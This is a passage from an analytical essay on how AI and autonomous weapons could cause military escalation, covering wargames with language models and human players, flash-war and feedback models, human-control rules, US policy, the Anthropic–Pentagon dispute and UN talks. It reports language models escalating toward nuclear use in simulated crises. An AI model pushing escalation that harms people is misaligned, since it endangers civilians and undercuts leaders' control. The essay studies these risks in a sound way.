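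Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do. The objection is weaker when the question is what advice a model might give a president, although a model playing a leader may behave differently from one advising a leader.

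One plausible explanation for the models' escalation is their training data. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. If this explanation is right, models have learned how states talk to their enemies rather than how leaders decide. Nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

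### Evidence of military use

Armed forces have been trying out language models for planning since at least 2023. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from that July that the Pentagon was testing five models in a simulated conflict. An Air Force colonel on the team said the military could deploy one very soon. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to generative AI. During the war with Iran, US forces used Claude as part of Maven.

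None of these reports describes a language model advising a leader in a nuclear crisis. The Iran case comes closest because it involved a real war, but the reported tasks concerned intelligence and conventional targets. Such use could be kept secret, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried it. An aide could also paste a question into an ordinary chatbot even if no government had decided to use one for nuclear advice, and a rule about nuclear command systems might not cover that.

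Panda and Reddie favour giving language models supporting tasks in wargames with human players, such as writing scenarios, organising notes and helping players think through an adversary's likely responses. A detail invented by the model would usually do little harm in an exercise, because the players can discuss it afterwards. But staff who get used to asking a model about an adversary's next move in exercises may also do so in a crisis, when they have less time to check the answer.

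## How automated forces can escalate against each other

Two automated systems that respond to each other can cause a disaster even if neither makes a mistake. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, probably because its seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if someone ordered one. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, and one copy reached more than $23 million before anyone intervened.

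Either rule would have worked well against a seller whose price stayed the same. Armed forces could escalate in a similar way if each side programmed its drones to answer an attack with slightly more force than it had received. The exchange could grow into a large battle even if neither side wanted one and the code had no errors.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He called an accident "normal" if it follows from the system's structure, even if it rarely happens. He named two conditions for such accidents. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people can't stop a failure from spreading.

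Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling, such as nuclear power plants. A dam is tightly coupled, since a breach quickly floods the valley below, but engineers mostly understand how its parts interact. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so people usually have time to correct mistakes.

Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. In one of his cases, on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for fighters to take off instead. Pilots started down the runway in aircraft armed with nuclear weapons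 before an officer drove out to stop them.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a rival theory, high-reliability theory, by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. On US Navy aircraft carriers they found constant training, backups for important tasks, and a rule that even junior sailors could halt a landing if they saw danger.

Sagan replied that backups can cause accidents. In the 1960s American bombers circled near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that officers could tell whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 one crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the bomber itself would have caused the kind of loss of contact it was meant to help officers interpret. Saltini and Pan draw a related lesson from nuclear power, where redundant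 safety systems were not enough on their own.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) is closer to the high-reliability view. He argues that militaries want their weapons to work, test them strictly and hesitate to adopt software they can't fully validate. But he accepts that the complex safeguards around nuclear weapons may fail, or even make an accident more likely.

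Both theories mainly describe a single organisation. Once two rival forces' weapons react to each other, the forces become one system that nobody manages. Even if each side is as careful as an aircraft carrier's crew, it cannot rehearse with the other side's software, because the other side keeps it secret.

### The flash war argument

In *Army of None*, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre argues that a conflict could escalate too fast for people to keep up if each side leaves decisions to software that reacts to the other side's software (summarised in Keating, 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*). The term "flash war" for such a conflict alludes to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 9% within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than an hour.

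American regulators traced much of the fall to an automated order to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program was instructed to sell in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs, also following their instructions, bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster.

The analogy fails when it comes to stopping the escalation and reversing its effects. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after it resumed. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which they could do because every trader has to accept the exchange's rules. No authority can halt two armies at once, and nobody can cancel a strike that has killed people.

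Physical limits make war safer in one respect than the analogy with automated trading suggests. Trading programs can swap thousands of contracts in seconds, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and launchers run out of missiles. These limits would give people time to step in, though not much if ships were already within range of each other.

A government might deliberately give up its chance to intervene. According to Keating, Horowitz imagined in 2019 that President Kennedy could have programmed warships to fire on any Soviet vessel that ran the blockade of Cuba. Soviet leaders who believed this might have turned back, as a driver in a game of chicken swerves after seeing the other driver throw away the steering wheel. But Kennedy would have had to trust the software to judge every ambiguous approach. Horowitz noted that few things matter more to militaries in a crisis than information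 and control over decisions, which is a good reason to doubt that many would take this risk.

### A simple model of response

Suppose that each side's software answers every attack with r times the force of the other side's last action, and that an answer comes every ten seconds. The size of the action then follows a simple rule:

action after n answers = first action × r^n

If each response is 1.5 times as large as the action it answers (r = 1.5), the action is about 58 times larger after ten responses, or 100 seconds, so one stray missile would lead to a volley of about 58. If r is 0.8, the action shrinks to about a tenth of its original size after ten responses, and the exchange dies out.

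The two sides can respond at different rates. As with the booksellers, the action grows if the product of the two rates is above 1.

| Side A's rate | Side B's rate | Action after ten answers (first action = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

One side can therefore end an exchange on its own by holding back enough. But side B, at a rate of 0.6, suffers more than it inflicts in every round, and its commanders may refuse to accept that.

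Sensor errors can cause escalation even when both sides program their systems to respond with less force than they receive. If each side sets its response at 0.9 times the force it detects, but its sensors overestimate each attack by 25%, each response will be about 1.125 times the actual attack. The force used more than triples after ten responses. Both governments could still show from their own records that they had always used less force than they received, because those records would contain the overestimates.

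If people need five minutes to understand what is happening, the software will give 30 answers in that time. At r = 1.5, the action would grow more than 190,000-fold, so in practice both sides would have fired everything they had. If a rule stops both systems after three answers, the action has grown only 3.4-fold when people take over. If they lower r to 0.8 before restarting the systems, the action falls below its original size within six more answers. If they leave r at 1.5, it reaches 58 times its original size after seven more. The pause helps only because it lets people change the response. It has to bind both sides, because a force that stops alone may come under fire while it waits.

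Real weapons would behave less regularly than this. Their software might ignore small attacks, or respond to a certain kind of target with everything available. Nobody has published a measured value of r for real forces. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) states that the source of the escalation is unknown even in wargames between AI players.

### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, explored this danger in a wargame with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues. In the game's imagined future, China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether conflicts could escalate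 at machine speed if forces made decisions that fast.

Players raised or lowered their systems' autonomy to signal resolve. The fighting killed people, and Wong says it was "a different game after that". The researchers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

The report concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. For example, a captain might see that an enemy ship has turned away to ease tensions, while software that only tracks threats might register only a change of course.

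RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends games with more scenarios. A single game can't show whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships and aircraft. It also didn't test real autonomous weapons, so the machines' speed and behaviour depended on assumptions built into the game. Experienced players found such escalation hard to manage once it began, but the game didn't measure how likely escalation is to start.

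### Later games with human players

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that earlier warnings about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews and illustrative games that never tested the warnings' claims. CSIS ran two exercises in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national-security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with a nuclear rival over a small ally. One group received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its forces, and the other was told that this was unknown. Both groups faced the same moves by the rival, which the designers had scripted to escalate in every round.

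The two groups did not differ significantly in their first response to the crisis or in how they judged the risk of nuclear war. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, players who did not know its AI capabilities chose stronger conventional attacks. They hoped a decisive blow would make up for their poor intelligence.

CSIS takes the similar early responses as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the design of the exercises doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the exercises only compared players who knew about the rival's AI with players who didn't. CSIS itself proposes adding a rival without AI in future. The exercises also couldn't produce a flash war, because the rival followed a fixed script and nothing the players did could make it respond faster.

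CSIS also argues that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. This may hold for a program that estimates an enemy's intentions, but it doesn't apply to a ship's gun that fires at anything within a set distance, because the gun makes no such estimate.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to studying an accident with an autonomous weapon. In its Taiwan wargame, also used to test language models, 214 experts in 48 teams advised an American president while small Chinese militia vessels surrounded a carrier group. The teams first recommended rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the game's next move, the president used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

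The researchers randomly varied the weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's training, and neither had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. Those choices did depend on whether China then escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. The 48 teams may have been too few to detect modest effects, but the result suggests that officials may give little weight to a weapon's error rate when they decide how to use it.

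Keating played a similar game from the Chinese side at Stanford's Hoover Institution. His group could switch on a system that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. All the groups required a person to give the final order to fire, and kept that rule however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned and killed American personnel anyway. The players' caution is evidence about how officials might behave, but the game's designers decided that the safeguard would fail.

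### From a conventional error to nuclear use

Conventional and nuclear forces share some radars, as well as satellites and missile launchers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* describes two American radars in Japan that detect missile launches. According to media reports that it calls credible, the United States also uses their data to defend its own territory against missiles. Chinese targeting software might list the radars only as obstacles to a conventional attack on bases in Japan, but American officers could see their loss as preparation for a nuclear attack on the United States.

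Next, the damage would have to make leaders fear for their nuclear deterrent. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure, but smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. The United States could lose both radars and still have its submarines, but a leader with a few dozen mobile launchers might worry far more about losing a command post, especially if drones were already searching for the launchers. Horowitz points out that mobile launchers are harder to destroy than to find, because they can move while the attacker relays their location and the weapons are in flight, but a frightened leader may not count on that.

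Finally, the leader would need to feel there was no time to check. Horowitz warns that fear of a very fast conventional war could push states to launch on warning, or to authorize officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. Software can also shorten the time by accident. Keating reports a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a nuclear-weapons scholar, in which an American long-range missile with a conventional warhead fails to launch at a target in China. A battle-management system reassigns the target to a submarine just off the coast. The choice is efficient, but it leaves China seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear.

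The largest relevant wargame only partly supports this path. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams respond to crises between two equal nuclear powers. They varied whether a team's own nuclear command was vulnerable to cyberattack and whether the team could hack the enemy's. Fear about their own vulnerabilities gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged some to hand launch authority to lower commanders or to automate it, which could make an accidental launch more likely. The greater danger came from teams that could hack the enemy's system, because overconfidence led them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. The game was about hacking, so its results apply to AI only by analogy.

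Real attacks on nuclear-related equipment have not so far led to nuclear use. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify a nuclear response, but Russia has not carried out that threat. Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, though he gives no source. Leaders in these wars had time to see that the attacks were limited. They might not have that time if many sensors failed within a few minutes.

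### Automated missile defence

The case for automatic fire is strongest in missile defence because ballistic missiles are so fast. Their speed led the US Army to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Shooting down a stray missile can also prevent escalation by stopping it from causing deaths that might prompt retaliation.

The other side may mistake the interceptors for an attack, as Chinese commanders do in Arnold and Toner's Bering Strait scenario. If both sides have automated their responses, the mistake can repeat. Suppose side A fires five missiles by mistake and side B's defences launch two interceptors at each. A's sensors now detect ten launches. If A's software fires a missile for every launch it detects, the number of missiles doubles in each round, although B has only defended itself. A good radar should soon show that the interceptors are not heading for A's territory, so a delay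 of even a minute before A fires could break the loop.

Many defence radars can also calculate where a missile came from. If B's software passes that location straight to one of B's own launchers, B's defence becomes an automatic counterattack. The enemy launcher it destroys may carry nuclear as well as conventional missiles.

### Can leaders stop after an accident?

Leaders have often chosen not to retaliate after a deadly or alarming accident. In March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* recalls two other incidents that did not lead to fighting. A Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, and Russian pilots forced an American drone into the Black Sea in 2023.

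Horowitz's explanation is that leaders dislike committing themselves in advance because they want to control escalation themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also calls it unlikely that any government will let machines decide on a nuclear launch, but it lists machine speed among the ways AI could make people more likely to start a war.

These cases are good evidence that one accident need not start a war, but weaker evidence about a flash war, because each was a single event and leaders had hours or days to respond. If Pakistan's defences had automatically fired at the Indian launcher, and India's had fired back, the two prime ministers would have learned of a battle, with deaths on both sides, instead of a stray missile.

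Rules agreed before a crisis could ensure that a human makes a decision between the first shot and the next. *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game run by two American research institutions, in which the United States and China sent large uncrewed fleets into the South China Sea. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their drones even if China refused to. The response model partly supports this conclusion. If China's systems responded at a rate of 1.5, an American rate of 0.8 would slow the escalation a great deal, but only a rate below about 0.67 would end it.

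Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that they could still retaliate after a first strike. If he is right, leaders with small or exposed arsenals are the most tempted to automate, and they also have the most to fear from a mistaken attack on a radar or a command post.

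## Human control requirements for conventional weapons

Most proposals to prevent accidents with autonomous weapons would require some form of human control. A rule can require a person to approve each attack, or to watch the weapon and stop it if something goes wrong. It can also require a commander, before switching the weapon on, to limit what it may attack, where and for how long. These rules help prevent different errors, and a weapon can meet one requirement but not another.

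### What a control rule can demand

A person who must approve each attack can reject a wrong target before anyone dies. But the weapon needs a working radio link to send its pictures back and receive an answer, so a strict approval rule would force a jammed drone to give up its attack. The situation can also change after approval. If an operator approves an attack on a parked lorry and the drone needs ten minutes to reach it, refugees may have climbed aboard by then.

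A stop function is most useful against a long run of errors. If 1,000 drones shared a flaw and together attacked a wrong target every two seconds, a supervisor who needed a minute to see what was happening and press the stop button would limit the damage to about 30 wrongful attacks. The button would be useless if all 1,000 drones dived within ten seconds. Jamming could also block the order to stop, unless the drones were designed to break off whenever they lost contact.

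Limits set in advance do not require a radio link or quick reactions from the operator. They matter because the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains. A time limit reduces this uncertainty. Suppose a loitering munition watches a road where one civilian vehicle passes every minute, and its software wrongly flags 2% of them as targets. If no real target appears, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is 18% in ten minutes and 70% in an hour.

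Limiting where the weapon can operate can help even more, because far fewer of the software's alerts are false where there are few civilians. Capping the number of attacks would limit the harm from a flaw shared across weapons. But all these limits depend on what the commander knew at launch, and refugees may fill an empty area within hours.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. A person who simply presses a button whenever the screen shows a target does not have meaningful control, but governments have not agreed on what else such control requires. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018, tracking and tracing.

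Tracking means that the weapon's behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to test for it is to change a morally important fact and see whether the weapon's behaviour changes. If a commander wants to destroy fuel lorries but would never attack an ambulance, the weapon should hold fire if the target is an ambulance instead. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 failed this test. Its crew did not want to attack a British aircraft, but the system's rules for recognising a missile also fitted a Tornado coming in to land.

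Tracing requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The Minab strikes show how this condition can fail. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected the Maven system to flag outdated records, but its maker says the system was not meant to do that. If both accounts are right, no one who understood the software had authority over the strikes.

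Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A weapon that hunts submarines in an empty stretch of sea could satisfy both while choosing its own targets, whereas a system in which an officer approves 60 targets an hour may satisfy neither. This makes the theory more useful than a count of human approvals, but harder to turn into a rule. A recogniser that wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles still distinguishes soldiers from civilians, though imperfectly, and the theory sets no maximum error rate. A weapon that tracks the right reasons will cause fewer accidents, while tracing mainly establishes who is accountable for them.

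### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

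The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets, so a fully autonomous weapon can comply. Campaigners for meaningful human control want a much stronger safeguard, according to NDTV. The directive's word "appropriate" is defensible, since a drone team hunting parked lorries can approve every shot but a crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles can't. But the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate.

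The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get operator input before continuing. Operators must be able to see the weapon's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change so much that the earlier review no longer covers them. This is a sensible precaution against distribution shift, because it stops a commander from using a weapon in a city when it was only approved for the desert.

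The exemptions are broad, though. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A new system like Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt, even though Patriot's accidents are among the best documented. Exempt weapons still go through legal review and ordinary procurement. The directive covers only weapons, so it appears to leave out decision-support software such as Maven.

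According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the policy aims to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. This is a narrower aim than keeping a human involved in every decision.

### Which accidents would the rules prevent?

The table applies each kind of rule to four real cases and to the hypothetical fleet with a shared flaw.

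| Case | Approval of each attack | Supervision with a stop function | Prior limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | No: the crew decided to fire | No: the crew believed the target was hostile | Probably: narrower rules for recognising missiles, or a safe corridor |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Possibly, if a launcher fired automatically, as Hawley reports | Unlikely: too little time | Unlikely: the false track looked like a ballistic missile |
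| Lancet-3 drone that hit debris, 2024 | No: it had locked onto a real target | Unlikely: it swerved at the last moment | Partly: a limit on place could keep it away from civilians |
| Minab school, 2026 | No: people approved the strike | No: commanders did not know of the error | Only with a fresh check, because the no-strike lists came from the same database |
| 1,000 drones with a shared flaw | Yes, if reviewers have independent evidence | Partly: it would prevent the later attacks | Partly: a cap on attacks would contain the error |

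An approval rule would have made no difference to the Tornado or the Minab school, because people had already approved both attacks based on bad information. Better information would have helped more. The rule would help most with the large fleet, where a reviewer looking at the pictures might notice that the drones had started to chase buses, but reviewing 1,000 attacks would take many people.

Requiring a named person to approve every target can still make someone answerable for a strike. Published accounts do not identify the officer who approved the Minab strike, and such a rule would at least give investigators someone to question. An officer who expects to be questioned may also ask for a recent satellite image before signing, which can prevent some accidents.

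Punishing an officer who had one minute and no independent evidence does little good. The database would still be uncorrected and the staff still short, so the next officer would probably make the same mistake.

### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon loosened its approach in 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reads the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

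The April targeting doctrine lets AI initiate actions under human monitoring. It also says that fast wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The doctrine acknowledges that this raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, so a commander would be answerable for a strike even if software had started it.

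The Joint Staff said the revision came from several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons. Outsiders can't easily judge it, because the only edition now public dates from 2018.

President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, and that deadline passed at the start of September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public policy. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions need an update but not an overhaul.

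The Pentagon is reorganising its work on autonomous weapons faster than the rules for them are changing. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, which will supply drones and robotic systems to all the armed forces, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

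A company can also try to limit by contract how its software is used. Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

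Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also held that people should make the final decision to use force, a position that would still apply if the models became reliable.

The talks failed, and the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two legal provisions. Anthropic challenged both designations, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judge thought the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though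 other parts of the government can still use it. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. There is a safety argument here, since an army that depends on software has a problem if the supplier can change it during a war. It is also fair to say that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights.

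Engineers who build a model may know its weaknesses better than the officers who buy it. A supplier's refusal also takes effect before anyone builds the weapon, and so before any operator could check it. But the Pentagon can turn to another supplier, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the reported use of Claude in the Iran campaign, where people made the final decisions. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets.

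### The defence bill for 2027

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time, so a standard of human control would be much more durable if Congress wrote it into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Liang, it would require weapons to meet this standard by letting operators supervise them, intervene or end their operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Weapons would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

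Such records could have settled whether AI helped to find the American targets in Iraq in 2024, though they would not prevent a mistake. The text also has clauses on testing, accident reports and nuclear launch. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so it was not hostile to the weapons.

The looser House version requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the detail to the department. A future defence secretary could more easily weaken human control under the House text.

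The bill was still unfinished in early December. The House passed its version 216–212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50–46 on 14 July (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), and staff of the two armed services committees began negotiating a compromise.

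On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took a first procedural step towards a package that could combine the defence bill with government funding. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that Thune hoped to release a text that weekend. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, also expected the final defence package within days. Neither article states which version of the human-control clauses the negotiators chose.

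If Congress doesn't finish the bill by 3 January 2027, it expires and work starts again under Democratic majorities in both chambers. The Senate committee's next chair would probably be Jack Reed, who co-wrote the legislation on which the bill's human-control clauses are based, so delay would not necessarily weaken those clauses.

### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people directly, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use, along with human supervision.

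One reason for the ban on targeting people is that they are hard to classify. A tank is a military object whatever its crew intends, but a person's legal status can depend on behaviour, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A herdsman with a rifle may look much like a fighter in footage from 200 metres up.

This ban would cover the reported use of the Kargu-2 against retreating fighters in Libya, if the drone did choose its own targets. It would not cover an attack on a tractor that the software misclassified as a tank, or the attack on the Tornado, because the weapon was aiming at an object in both cases, even though people were inside. It also would not cover Israel's Lavender system, which listed people but left the attack to human officers.

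Predictability is harder to define. A commander may know that a recogniser wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles without knowing which ones. If the ban covers every weapon whose individual errors nobody can foresee, it probably covers everything that uses machine learning. If it covers only weapons whose overall error rate nobody can estimate, it allows the recogniser where the 2% figure holds but not in snow, where the error rate is unknown. A workable ban would have to depend on the conditions of use, so the same weapon might be legal over the sea but illegal over a town.

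### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of that meeting. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that the law of war applies to it. They require control and human judgement to comply with that law. They also include measures on responsibility and measures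 to reduce risk over the weapon's whole life, the latter based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects.

Even this much agreement was new. The American delegate said the group had long been unable to agree on a common description of these weapons. But Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which seems to allow a commander to set limits in advance and never see the target. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human control. France listed several missing subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

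These omissions matter for accidents because a software update can change a weapon's behavior as much as a new sensor would, and a weapon that can extend its own search area could search beyond the limits its commander set.

In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The vote can't bind the countries that opposed it, which include some of the leading makers of autonomous weapons.

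The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, and held up the agenda. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

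The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend what legal form it should take. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that governments would decide only at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

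The timetable falls between the two sides' demands. Campaigners and the Red Cross had wanted one year of work towards binding rules, and the United States had proposed five years towards a non-binding text.

### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, argues that governments should act before autonomous weapons become standard military practice. An army that has bought a million drones and trained its crews to use them will be reluctant to give them up. The three groups also warn that these weapons could weaken accountability for unlawful killings.

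A shared text could also prevent each country from interpreting the law of war in its own way, a danger Austria raised in September. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians and requires feasible precautions, but it does not specify how long a drone may search without a human operator or how large an area it may cover. Two commanders trying to obey the law could therefore accept very different risks of killing the wrong people.

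Accidents between rival forces are another reason, because a pause must bind both automated forces to stop them from escalating. This argument doesn't assume that autonomous weapons are immoral, so it should appeal to governments that want to keep them.

### The case against one

Russia's delegate said in September that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional bans. He accepted that human control is important but thought each state should decide what form it takes. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. More accurate weapons might spare civilians, and a broad ban could then lead to more deaths, but the hit rates published in Ukraine can't show whether such weapons spare civilians.

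In the Geneva process, the United States delegate praised the agreed text on human judgement, asked for more detailed work on how existing law applies, and proposed that governments exchange information about how they carry out their legal duties. A non-binding text could be easier to revise as the technology changes, and it might attract countries that would never ratify a treaty. India worried that new rules could stigmatise the technology or hold back legitimate research.

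Compliance is also difficult to verify. A change of orders can make the same drone autonomous, so an inspector who examined it in a hangar might learn nothing about how soldiers use it. A government that obeyed a treaty could then face a rival that falsely claimed to obey it.

This is a strong objection to relying on a treaty alone, but a weaker objection to any common rules. Many limits that prevent accidents also benefit the army that adopts them, because they make its drones less likely to attack its own side or start a battle by mistake. Governments have less reason to cheat on a time limit that protects their own troops than on a ban that would make them lose a battle.

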